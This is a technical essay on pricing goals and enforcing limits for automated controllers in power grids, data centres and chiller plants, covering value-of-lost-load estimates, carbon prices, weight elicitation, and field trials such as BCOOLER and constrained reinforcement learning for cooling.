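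But the direct orders stayed in force long after the line came back and led to about $800,000 in compensation payments. The units had opposite effects on the two overloads, so relieving one could worsen the other. Milton argues that better penalty prices would have let the software balance the two overloads at much lower cost.

A price on a limit also makes sense only if the limit itself does. Cold air cools power lines, so they can carry more in winter, but some of MISO's line owners don't switch to winter ratings until 1 December. Milton found that one line's summer rating caused $63 million in congestion costs in the two months before the owner changed the rating.

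Grid operators price near misses too. They keep spare generation in reserve, and running short of it makes a blackout more likely. Hansen (2024), in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, describes MISO's proposal to set the price of missing reserves at

$$\text{price} = V \times \Pr(\text{blackout} \mid \text{reserves left})$$

with *V* at $35,000 per MWh and a cap of $6,000 on the result. A 10% chance of having to cut customers off would give a price of $3,500, and any chance above about 17% would reach the cap. A data centre could price a missing spare chiller in the same way.

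Such prices work only if people let them apply. On 10 March 2025, MISO's dispatch ran short of plants that could raise their output fast enough. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025) calculated that the price should have been $3,500 per MWh for 20 minutes. Operators' manual adjustments hid the shortage, lowered prices by about $3,000 and had a $71 million effect on the market. MISO agreed that the adjustments weren't ideal.

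### The value of a lost megawatt-hour

MISO's value of lost load stayed at $3,500 per MWh from 2007. It came from a weighted average of two estimates, $1,470 for households and $15,250 for small service businesses:

$$0.85 \times 1{,}470 + 0.15 \times 15{,}250 \approx 3{,}500$$

Federal regulators approved raising MISO's value of lost load to $10,000, effective by early autumn 2025 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). Texas adopted a value of $35,685 in August 2024 for planning studies and other uses, according to Utility Dive. The gap depends more on whose losses each figure counts than on differences between the two regions.

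| Estimate | Customers counted | $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| MISO, 2007 | 85% households, 15% small service businesses | 3,500 |
| MISO, 2023 data | Same mix | 13,639 |
| MISO, 2023 data | 35% households, 31% small and 34% large businesses | 36,889 |
| Texas, 2024 | All customers | 35,685 |
| Texas, 2024 | All except those connected directly to transmission lines | 61,394 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are for a one-hour outage. MISO's $10,000 lies between the one-hour and two-hour values for the 2007 mix. Hansen calls it a low-end estimate and defends it by noting that utilities often cut off households first, whose losses per megawatt-hour are much smaller. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) also accounts for which customers lose power, but in Texas this raises the estimate. Large factories connected to transmission lines rarely lose power in a shortage, and excluding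 them nearly doubles the average. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, recommended the lower figure, which includes them, because it knew of no other region that left them out.

Brattle, a consultancy, surveyed 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses by email. It asked businesses what a described outage would most likely cost them. It asked households whether they would pay a one-off fee for backup power during the outage, and varied the fee. Only 3.4% of the households and 1.2% of the businesses it approached completed the survey. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $25,000 to $53,000.

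For a one-hour outage, the value was $3,964 per MWh for households, $22,721 for medium and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. A small shop's loss may be moderate, but it uses so little electricity that the loss per MWh is very high. Brattle's published averages imply that small businesses use only about 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the statewide price of $35,685. That price is somewhat suspect because it depends so heavily on one small group's guesses.

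The price also depends on how long the outage lasts. In Texas it falls to $10,435 per MWh for an eight-hour outage, because much of the damage comes at the start. MISO's plan lowers the price to $5,000 after four hours of blackouts and to $2,000 if they continue for days. A high price attracts imports and encourages customers to use less, but it can also ruin companies that have to buy power during a long emergency. The cut to $2,000 is meant to limit their bills. It has little to do with harm to customers, since $2,000 is below every system-wide estimate that Hansen gives.

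Texas uses reliability criteria as well as a price. The reliability framework that ERCOT proposed to the Public Utility Commission of Texas has separate criteria for how often outages occur, how large they are and how long they last. A criterion based only on the expected number of outages a year would count a brief local outage the same as a three-day statewide blackout.

### Internal carbon prices

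A company can price carbon by estimating the damage a tonne of emissions does, working out what it would cost to meet its own emissions target, or copying the price of permits in a carbon market. Damage estimates depend heavily on how much weight they give to the future. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate was about $190 a tonne with a discount rate of 2% a year, but $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. The $67 load shift is worth doing at all three prices, so a company considering it doesn't need to decide which of these discount rates is right.

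In the European Union, power stations buy permits for their emissions, so electricity prices include part of the cost of carbon. An optimiser that adds the full estimated cost of carbon damage to the electricity bill counts that part twice.

It also matters whether anyone pays the internal price. Some companies use it only in calculations, while others charge departments for their emissions. If the price exists only inside the optimiser, the load shift's $20,000 cost comes out of the facility manager's budget, with no credit for the 300 tonnes avoided, so the manager has a good reason to switch the carbon term off.

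### Google's scheduler as a worked case

Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters*, describe a system that put prices on carbon and peak power across Google's data centres. Each day it forecasts the next day's carbon intensity and demand for computing, then sets an hourly limit on the computing capacity open to work that can wait. In simplified form, the objective for each cluster of machines is

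$$\min \; \lambda_c \sum_h a_h P_h + \lambda_p \max_h P_h$$

where *P*<sub>h</sub> is power use in hour *h*, *a*<sub>h</sub> is the grid's average carbon intensity, *λ*<sub>c</sub> is the price of carbon and *λ*<sub>p</sub> is the price of peak power. The peak term is there because Google has to build enough capacity for the busiest hour.

The carbon price and the capacity price can favor different decisions. Suppose the system moves 1 MW of load for four hours, from a time when the grid's carbon intensity is 0.6 tonnes per MWh to a time when it is 0.4. Measured by average intensity, that saves 0.8 tonnes, worth $80 at $100 a tonne. If a megawatt of capacity costs $10 million and lasts 15 years, it costs about $1,800 a day. The move is worthwhile if it fills a quiet period, but not if it creates a new peak that Google would have to build capacity for.

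This design puts no price on service. Search, Maps, YouTube and cloud customers' machines are exempt from load shifting. Video processing, some machine learning and other work that can wait must still get its full day's capacity, so that it finishes within 24 hours. If a cluster does less work than expected, the system stops shifting that cluster's load. No carbon price could make Google drop the jobs, a protection that Lee and colleagues' single reward lacked.

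Power use fell by 1 to 2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. This modest figure measures the size of the shift, not the emissions avoided. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of Texas, the same kind of average signal raised emissions at the eastern site. A higher carbon price there would probably have raised them further by moving more load in the wrong direction.

### Asking people for weights

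When no market or survey supplies a price, someone has to ask the people in charge for one. One way is swing weighting, which starts from the worst case on every aim. For the three cooling settings in the previous section, the worst case is a cost of $100,000 and 14 minutes of overheating a year. The manager says which improvement on that matters most, gives it 100 points and scores the other against it. If cutting overheating to 2 minutes gets 100 points and cutting the cost to $80,000 gets 50, then avoiding 12 minutes of overheating is worth twice as much as saving $20,000. That is $40,000, or about $3,300 a minute.

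People tend to pay too little attention to the size of the swing. If the question had been about cutting overheating from 14 minutes to 8, many managers would still have given it about 100 points, which doubles the price of a minute. People also tend to give an aim more total weight when the questionnaire splits it into parts, so "service" gets fewer points than "overheating", "slow responses" and "dropped jobs" together.

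Asking managers to choose between two settings avoids the need for scores. If setting B costs $12,000 less than setting A but allows 10 more minutes of overheating, a manager who prefers A values avoiding a minute of overheating at more than $1,200. Software can pick each new pair to halve the remaining range, so four answers narrow a range of $500 to $8,500 to one that is $500 wide. Brattle's household survey is a simple version of this method and has known weaknesses. The first fee people see can anchor their later answers, a question about outages alone can make outages seem more important than they are, and people don't always do what they say they would.

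The third method infers weights from past decisions. In machine learning, the automated version is called inverse reinforcement learning. The method uses real choices, but those choices may have had other causes. An operator who has run setting A for years may never have heard of B, or may get blamed for overheating but never for the electricity bill. Software trained on the decisions of MISO's operators on 10 March 2025 might give almost no weight to running out of reserves. According to Brattle's review of earlier studies, buying a generator may not be worthwhile where outages are rare, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how much an outage would hurt.

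Comparing prices from two methods is worthwhile because it shows whether they differ enough to change the decision. In the cooling example, the optimiser picks A at any price above about $1,670 a minute, so $3,300 and $6,700 lead to the same choice.

### Pricing risk to life

An outage price can include danger to people even if nobody decided it should. Uptime's category for "serious" outages combines financial losses with possible safety concerns. Brattle's sample includes people for whom losing power could be life-threatening, and households with medical needs answered the same backup-fee question as everyone else.

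Governments openly put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure US transport agencies use. The best argument for setting a price openly is that every safety budget implies one anyway. If one plant spends $50 million per expected death prevented and another refuses to spend $1 million to prevent one, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives.

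There are also serious objections to setting these prices. The amount people will pay depends on their means, and Brattle notes that poorer households may report lower values because they can't afford more. The people at risk are often not the ones who save money, and they may never have agreed to the trade-off.

An optimiser adds a practical problem because it can trade risk for money repeatedly. At $13 million a life, a one-in-ten-million risk of killing a worker costs $1.30. A controller that acts every five minutes would accept that risk whenever it saved $2. If it did so every time, it would save about $210,000 over a year and create a 1% chance of a death, and the objective would count this as a success. That chance is ten times the yearly risk of one in 1,000 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards as about the most a worker should face. The controller's estimate of a risk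 as small as one in ten million could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

British safety practice combines a limit on risk with a price. No saving justifies a risk above the limit, and an employer must keep reducing a risk below it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For an infrastructure optimiser, this suggests using a price on life when deciding how much protection to build, and hard limits when the plant is running.

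### When departments disagree

Finance, operations and sustainability staff may each give a reasonable price and still want different things. The example below uses invented prices and the two proposals from the start of this section.

| Department | Price of a tonne | Cost of a serious outage | Load shift | Warmer setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | $20 | $10 million | No | Yes |
| Operations | $20 | $300 million | No | No |
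| Sustainability | $200 | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

If the company averages the prices, it gets $80 a tonne and about $107 million an outage, and accepts both proposals. If it uses the medians instead, it rejects the load shift. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Operations could block the warmer setpoint by claiming that an outage costs $1 billion, which would raise the average to $340 million. The median wouldn't change, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels.

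Some of these disagreements are about facts. Operations may name a high price because its engineers think the setpoint adds far more than 0.1 points of risk. It helps to get the probability from engineers, the losses from finance and customers, and the carbon price from whoever answers for the company's climate target. A better proposal may remove the conflict. If the company spent $100,000 of the setpoint's saving on a spare pump that cancelled the extra risk, it could make both changes and still save $80,000 a year, and all three departments would prefer that to the current arrangement.

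If nobody sets a price for carbon, the available data may determine it by default. Donnellan and colleagues' survey found that 87% of operators collect data on power use, but only 31% on the emissions from the electricity they buy. An optimiser with no emissions data gives carbon a price of zero, even if the sustainability department would set a higher one.

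## Writing down the limits of a real plant

A plant has dozens of limits that its managers would never think to price, and most exist only in engineers' heads or in the old controller's code. The best-documented attempt to write them out for an optimiser comes from two live trials that Luo and colleagues described in 2022. BCOOLER, a learning controller from DeepMind and Google, took turns with a rule-based controller from Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university chiller plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

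BCOOLER's objective was to minimise the chiller plant's energy use, counted in five-minute steps. At one of the sites it had these twelve settings to work with:

| Equipment | Settings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature for each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| | Number running | 0–3 |
| Free cooling | Water temperature | 42–52°F |
| | Number of chillers in this mode | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers | Water temperature | 40–100°F |
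| | Number running | 1–3 |
| Condenser-water pumps | Flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| | Number running | 1–3 |
| Chilled-water pumps | Pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| | Number running | 1–3 |

The list of limits was much longer. After many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, the team had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. A limit on a setting might cap one chiller's setpoint at 42°F, which software can check before it sends the command. A limit on a reading might require the supply water to stay at or below 45°F (7°C) for the next 15 minutes. The water temperature depends partly on the weather and on how many people walk into the shopping centre.

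### How the controller chose

BCOOLER had about a minute in each five-minute step to decide. Trying just four values of each continuous setting would give around 10 million combinations. The software therefore built combinations one setting at a time and dropped any that broke a limit on settings before adding the next setting. This left about 100,000 candidates, most of them close to the current settings.

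Ten neural networks then assessed every candidate. They had the same design but started from different random weights and were trained on the data in a different order. Each network took in the 12 proposed settings and 50 sensor readings, which the team had picked from 176, and predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited readings would reach in that time.

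For a reading with an upper limit *u*, a candidate survived only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions, *σ* is their standard deviation and *α* was set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the candidate stays. If it is 0.5°F, the total is 45.1°F and the candidate goes.

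In 95% of steps, BCOOLER chose the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use among those that passed the filter, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it chose at random among promising candidates that had passed the same filter, favouring those with more uncertain predictions so it could learn from the results.

The margin is smaller than it may look. Even if *σ* measured the forecast error perfectly and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate right at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six. But *σ* measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. Ten networks trained on the same mild month can make similar predictions for a hot day that are all wrong.

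Early versions had a worse problem. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant for months, so the networks learned to predict from weather and load alone. A network like that makes the same prediction for all 100,000 candidates, so the filter keeps all of them or none. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this, because the predictions fitted the old records well.

The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, at one site one chiller used less power than two when the building needed 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW of heat removal), but more than two when it needed 800 tons. The team then gave each group of predictions its own short list of inputs. It also stopped training on the old controller's records, even though they outnumbered the other records about ten to one.

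The limit on switching chillers never fitted this scheme. To protect the chillers, the managers allowed them to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, BCOOLER would have had to predict whether the remaining ones could provide enough cooling for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the team wrote ordinary rules for the number of chillers running and left the other settings to the learned model.

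### Neither a price nor a guarantee

Small breaches of the limits on readings were acceptable, which suggests soft limits, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. Hard limits wouldn't work either, because nobody can guarantee a future temperature. As a compromise, BCOOLER's filter treated every limit as hard when choosing a setting, but readings still breached some limits when the predictions were wrong.

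Under this compromise, the filter had no way to pick the least bad candidate when all of them failed, so control went back to Trane's rules. Those rules didn't use the new list, so they could break the same limit that had ruled out every candidate.

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe another way to set penalties. They studied a heating network at a research factory, where two gas-fired units produce both heat and electricity. Gas, electricity and maintenance had prices, but frequent switching and water that was too cool did not, so the engineers used the old rule-based controller as a reference for those weights. This makes the weights easier to justify but carries over whatever balance the old rules struck.

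The software enforced one requirement directly. The manufacturer specified an average run of at least three hours for the gas-fired units, so the software did not let a unit stop sooner. In a 90-day simulation, the units averaged 4.4 hours per run under the learning controller and 15.6 hours under the old rules. Both figures meet the requirement, but longer runs cause less wear. The old rules had kept runs far longer than the minimum, but nobody had written that down as a limit.

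People may find it easier to say how much they will let a limit be breached than to put a price on the breach. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) lets users set a budget for the running average of room temperature breaches, measured in Kelvin-hours. One Kelvin-hour is a breach of 1°C for an hour or 2°C for half an hour. In an occupied home, breaches stayed near or below the budget. A chiller plant would also need a cap on the size of a breach, because ten hours at 1°C over the limit count the same as one hour at 10°C over.

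### One limit in words

Some limits were hard to write even when everyone agreed on them. Luo and colleagues give this example:

$$t_1 \le \min\Bigl(h_3,\; 3 + \max\bigl(h_1,\; \min\bigl(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> is a measured temperature, and the other letters are a mixture of measurements and values that the facility manager chose and could change. The team doesn't identify them individually, but the formula looks like a reset schedule, a common rule that lets a plant supply warmer water in mild weather. On that reading, *o*<sub>1</sub> is the outdoor temperature, and the limit in words is:

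*The water may be at most 3 degrees warmer than its target. The target is l*<sub>1</sub> *when it is l*<sub>2</sub> *or cooler outside and h*<sub>1</sub> *when it is h*<sub>2</sub> *or hotter, and it changes in a straight line in between. The water may never be warmer than h*<sub>3</sub>*.*

Suppose the manager wants a target of 50°F in mild weather and 42°F in hot weather, with a ceiling of 52°F.

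| Outdoor temperature | Target | Warmest water allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60°F or below | 50°F | 52°F |
| 70°F | 46°F | 49°F |
| 80°F or above | 42°F | 45°F |

If someone enters the two targets the wrong way round, the formula still runs without an error message. But it allows 52°F in all weather, which is 7 degrees too warm on the hottest days. An energy-saving optimiser would probably set the temperature to 52°F even on those days.

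### How bad limits showed themselves

BCOOLER sometimes had no permitted action left. This could happen even when each limit was sensible on its own. Suppose one limit requires 1,800 gallons of condenser water a minute for each running chiller, another allows at most 2,500 gallons a minute per pump, and a third allows only two pumps at once. Two chillers need 3,600 gallons a minute, which is within the 5,000 the pumps can supply. Three chillers need 5,400, which is more than the pumps can supply, so the conflict appears only when the plant needs a third chiller, such as on a hot afternoon.

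Engineers also found over-tight limits by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, Trane's controller had done something that BCOOLER would have done if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits. The old controller's behaviour is good evidence that the plant can tolerate an action, but only for as long and as often as the old controller took it. If it ran a pump very slowly for ten minutes a week, an optimiser might do so all day to save energy. A limit on duration would then be safer than no limit.

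Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Overall, BCOOLER met the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate doesn't measure how large the breaches were or how long they lasted.

An overall comparison can also hide a problem with one limit. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learning controller with a rule-based one for an Australian university's chillers. The learning controller was more efficient, but it more often ran chillers below their minimum load, though only briefly and when little cooling was needed. The paper still rates the learning controller's adherence to limits as better overall.

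### When the sensor is wrong

Every limit on a reading depends on the sensor's accuracy. In Luo and colleagues' plants, all the chillers fed one supply pipe. When only one chiller was running, its sensor and the pipe's sensor should have shown nearly the same temperature. They often didn't, and the gap changed suddenly when somebody recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

BCOOLER learned to allow for the gap. In one example, the pipe had a limit of 45°F and the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's. A chiller setpoint of 45°F therefore produced a pipe reading of 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F instead, and the pipe reading rose to 45°F. The team counts this as an improvement, which is correct if the pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually at 47°F and exceeded the limit, even though the recorded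 temperature was within it.

Recalibration could also suddenly make the learned correction wrong. The team retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far. A day adds about 300 examples and a month about 10,000, so data recorded with the old offset could outweigh data recorded with the new one for some time.

The team also found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. If a sensor reports 7°C and the software reads it as 7°F, an upper limit of 45°F appears to be met even when the water gets much too warm, and nobody notices. A lower limit of 40°F appears to be breached all the time, so the software has no permitted action and people notice at once. A sensor stuck at 44°F can also hide a breach of the upper limit. The team turned the faults from the first site into a checklist, which made the data checks at the second site much quicker.

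### What the trials measured

The team ran BCOOLER and Trane's controller on alternate days for three months at each site, because weather and cooling load affect a plant's energy use too strongly for a simple before-and-after comparison to be informative. It discarded data from the two hours after every handover and sorted the rest by cooling load and outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. It then compared the controllers hour by hour under similar conditions and averaged the differences, weighted by how much time the plant spent in each set of conditions. BCOOLER saved about 9% of the chiller plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites.

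These are credible results for those plants in those months. The team had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the saving over a typical untuned plant may be larger. The figures are in line with other field tests. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 104 papers in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025) and judged the test methods in 71% of them potentially unreliable. Energy savings averaged 15% in the remaining commercial tests.

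A yearly saving is harder to infer. The trials took place between seasons, and BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had capacity to spare. The averaging may also overstate the saving. Suppose a plant normally draws 100 kW half the time and 400 kW the other half, and the AI saves 20% at the lower load and 5% at the higher. The percentages average 12.5%, but the plant saves only 8% of its energy. Luo and colleagues weighted by time and charted savings as percentages, so their totals may have this bias. They also give no confidence intervals, but only 9% of the papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review did.

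The trials were also too short to test the parts of the system separately, so no one can tell how much of the saving came from the learned model. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers, and the team fixed software during the trials. Savings grew over time at one site, perhaps because BCOOLER had more data, the software had been fixed, or autumn weather left more room to save.

The savings also leave out any extra power that the building's air fans used when BCOOLER made the chilled water warmer. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how large such an error can be. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated an optimiser that controlled the heating in a quarter of a building during a cold spell. That quarter's bill fell by 18%, but its rooms drew heat from the others, and the whole building saved only 1.5%. The error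 in the BCOOLER trials would come from fan power instead of heat drawn from other rooms, and it could be far smaller, but nobody measured it.

The method may also not transfer beyond the two sites where it succeeded. Rawat describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Lademann and colleagues' controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kWh in simulation. On the real network, it cost 8.6 cents per kWh and its water fell 3.5°C short of the target temperature, compared with 8.3 cents and 1.1°C under the old rules. That test lasted only three days and the starting conditions differed. The controller had trained in a simulator, whereas BCOOLER learned from the plants themselves.

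### A procedure for finding the limits

Luo and colleagues' difficulties suggest a way to do this work at another plant, starting before the optimiser controls anything.

Engineers should interview the facility managers who run the plant, and show them specific cases rather than ask for a complete list of limits. Some cases can come from the plant's history and others from the optimiser's proposals, such as running three chillers on a mild day. For each limit, the engineers should record the sensor, the unit, how long a breach may last and the reason, so that anyone who later wants to relax the limit can tell whether it protects a compressor or reflects a habit.

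Replaying a year of past data, recorded every five minutes, allows every limit to be checked at about 105,000 moments. If the old controller broke a limit a fifth of the time and nobody complained, the limit is probably too tight or the sensor is wrong. If a reading never came near its limit, the units are worth rechecking. Replay can't test conditions that the old controller never produced, so the interviews need invented cases too.

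**Feasibility testing.** Engineers should check that at least one action is permitted in each combination of weather and load, including the hottest expected day and a day with a chiller out of service. If a combination has no permitted action, software can find limits that conflict. It removes each limit in turn and searches again for a permitted action. If it finds one, it puts the limit back. Otherwise, it leaves the limit out. With 83 limits, this takes 83 searches and leaves a small group that can't all be met at once. Relaxing one of them resolves that conflict, though there may be others.

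To test the new limits against the old controller, engineers can run the optimiser for a few weeks without letting it send commands, while the software logs each action of the old controller that the limits would forbid. A manager then decides whether the limit is too strict, the old controller was at fault, or the action is acceptable only for a short time. Engineers should count breaches separately for each limit and record their size and duration.

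**Every change to a limit should go back through the replay and the feasibility test**, because relaxing one limit can expose a conflict or a gap elsewhere. Both should also be repeated after a sensor is recalibrated or a new pump is installed. This takes skilled labour, which few studies report. Khabbazi and colleagues cite one commercial project with model predictive control that took 239 person-days, including 70 for preparation and 60 for deployment. At a small plant, that much work could cost more than the energy it saves.

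## Keeping a learning controller within its limits

A written limit has no effect unless something enforces it on the controller. Engineers usually combine several layers of protection because each can fail in a different way.

| Layer | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing, since a breach only costs points | A large enough saving pays for a breach |
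| Constrained training | Breaches stay within a budget on average, if training works and conditions don't change | Single breaches of any size |
| Check on each action | No command goes out if the check predicts a breach | The prediction is wrong, or no action passes |
| Fallback to the old controller | A familiar controller takes over | It takes over too late, or can't cope either |
| Interlock | The equipment stops at a physical limit, whatever the software commands | It interrupts the service, and it responds only to what it measures |

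### Learning from penalties

A controller that learns from penalties on live equipment has to break limits to find out how breaches are penalised. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) counted such breaches in simulation in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their learning agent controlled a simulated data centre's cooling for 50 days, choosing an air temperature and airflow every 15 minutes, which made about 4,800 decisions. It earned points for keeping the room near a target temperature and lost points for straying from it. In some of the tests, the room exceeded its 32°C limit more than 1,000 times. Some breaches exceeded the limit by more than 15°C, even with a target of 21°C.

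No operator would let a controller make its early mistakes in a real server room. The controller can learn from a simulator or from old operating records instead, but the records of a well-run plant contain few breaches of the limits to learn from.

### Giving breaches a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning counts breaches separately from the reward and limits their total:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d$$

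Here *π* is the policy, *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, *c*<sub>t</sub> is the size of any breach and *d* is the budget. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. During training, the software subtracts *λ* points for each unit of breach and keeps adjusting *λ*, which is called a multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

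*C* is the total breach under the current policy, and *η* sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty. Ideally, the multiplier settles at the limit's shadow price.

Rawat demonstrates the method on a simulated factory that must cut its carbon emissions to 30% of what they would be without a limit. Each unit of output costs 3 more with clean energy than with dirty energy but emits 2.5 tons less CO<sub>2</sub>, so avoiding a ton costs 1.20. The shadow price in the exact solution is also 1.20, and the learned multiplier settled fairly close to it, at 1.40. Over ten training runs, discounted emissions averaged 28.4 tons against a budget of 31.35.

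The ten controllers varied widely around this average. Its standard error was 3.6 tons, which for ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons, so several of the controllers probably went over budget. An operator would install only one of them and would have to test that one.

A controller can meet its budget and still break a limit badly. If the budget allows an average excess of 0.2°C over a day, the room can be 4.8°C (24 × 0.2) too warm for one hour and within the limit for the other 23. The budget also covers an *expected* total, so a controller can stay within the limit for weeks and then use several weeks' allowance in one afternoon. Discounting gives later breaches less weight, so with Rawat's discount factor of 0.95, a breach 100 steps from now counts for only 0.6% as much as one now.

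A breach budget of zero allows no breaches, because breaches can't be negative and their average is zero only if there are none. But the multiplier can then never fall, and training can only show that no breach happened in the situations it covered.

### Checking actions and taking over

A check on each action works while the plant is running. Wang and colleagues' version predicts the temperature of the room's hot zone from a heat balance. In steady conditions,

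$$T_{\text{room}} = T_{\text{supply}} + k\,\frac{P}{f}$$

where *P* is the heat from the computers, *f* is the airflow and *k* is a constant. If the prediction is above the limit, the software looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that brings it back down.

Suppose the limit is 32°C, the controller proposes supply air at 22°C, and the computers will warm that air by 12°C, to a predicted 34°C. The software could lower the supply temperature to 20°C or raise the airflow by 20% so that the air warms by only 10°C. Which change is "smaller" depends on how engineers scale degrees against kilograms of air per second. This comparison doesn't account for energy use, although 20% more airflow takes about 73% more fan power.

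The formula comes from physics, so Wang and colleagues could fit it to records of safe operation and still use it to predict unsafe temperatures. A neural network needed examples of unsafe operation to do the same. Wang and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate the old controller before letting it explore. In simulation, the formula and the imitation training together cut breaches by 94.5 to 99% compared with penalties alone.

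When no action passed the check, Luo and colleagues' filter handed control back to the old rules. Other systems hand over control when a reading crosses a threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that if this threshold is the limit itself, every takeover comes after at least one breach, so the threshold has to be lower. If a room can warm by 0.5°C a minute and the old controller needs six minutes to stop the temperature rising, it has to take over when the room is still 3°C below the limit. That margin reduces the range in which the optimiser can save energy.

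An interlock should be independent of the optimiser, with its own sensor and its own connection to the equipment, and the optimiser's account should have no permission to change its trip point. Interlocks can fail, so staff need to test them. Each interlock also responds to only one condition. The switch that stops a chiller before its water freezes doesn't protect servers from overheating, and stopping the chiller may cause them to overheat. An optimiser that saves energy by running close to a trip point can therefore make the service less reliable even when the interlock works perfectly.

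### A reward formula in a working data centre

Zhan and colleagues tested their controller in a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. Its reward at each step is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\bigl(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\bigr) - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m - \beta_4 \sum_m \ln\bigl(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\bigr)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*<sub>0</sub> | A constant that keeps the reward positive |
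| *f*<sub>m</sub><sup>3</sup> | Fan speed of air-cooling unit *m*, cubed |
| *T*<sub>n</sub> − *ρ*<sub>T</sub> | How far cold-aisle sensor *n* is above its limit |
| *o*<sub>m</sub> | How far the unit's chilled-water valve is open |
| *L*<sub>m</sub> − *ρ*<sub>L</sub> | How far the air leaving the unit is above a limit that the site's engineers helped to choose |
| *β*<sub>1</sub> to *β*<sub>4</sub> | Weights |

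Before weighting, one cold-aisle sensor costs the controller this many points:

| Sensor reading | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 3°C below the limit | 0.05 |
| 1°C below | 0.31 |
| At the limit | 0.69 |
| 1°C above | 1.31 |
| 2°C above | 2.13 |
| 10°C above | 10.00 |

The penalty begins below the limit, which encourages the controller to stay some distance from it. Above the limit, each further degree adds at most one point.

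The weights determine how large a saving must be to outweigh a breach. Zhan and colleagues set each weight to one divided by that term's average in the old operating records, so each of the four terms averaged one point. This puts the terms on a common scale, but the weights don't reflect how much damage overheating does.

Suppose a room has 40 cold-aisle sensors that normally read 3°C below the limit. If one sensor rises to 1°C above the limit, the controller loses 0.65 points. Slowing every fan by 30% from its usual speed earns about 0.66, so the controller would score slightly higher by allowing the hot spot. If all 40 sensors rose to 1°C above the limit, it would lose 26 points, far more than any fan saving could earn. With these invented but plausible numbers, the formula is much better at protecting the whole room than at protecting one rack.

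The temperature weight seemed high enough on a small test rig. Zhan and colleagues multiplied it by 5 and by 10, and the cold aisle stayed within its limit every time, with little change in energy use. But the rig had only one cooling unit and 22 servers, so it had far fewer places than a full-size data center where a hot spot could go undetected.

The controller also learned entirely from existing records, 15 to 20 months of them per room, and training discouraged actions that differed from the recorded ones. In operation, each command was the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. This protected the equipment from sudden changes, but because the policy ran every five minutes, a command took 20 minutes to fully reflect a jump in load.

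### Two thousand hours in production

The data centre's operator let the learning controller run 4 of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units in each of two rooms, then 6, then all of them. In the early stages, ordinary controllers still ran the remaining units and could make up for some of its mistakes. The cold aisles stayed below their 25°C limit throughout more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024.

That is a good record, but fairly short for judging rare events. If breaches happened independently and at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without any would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 13 a year.

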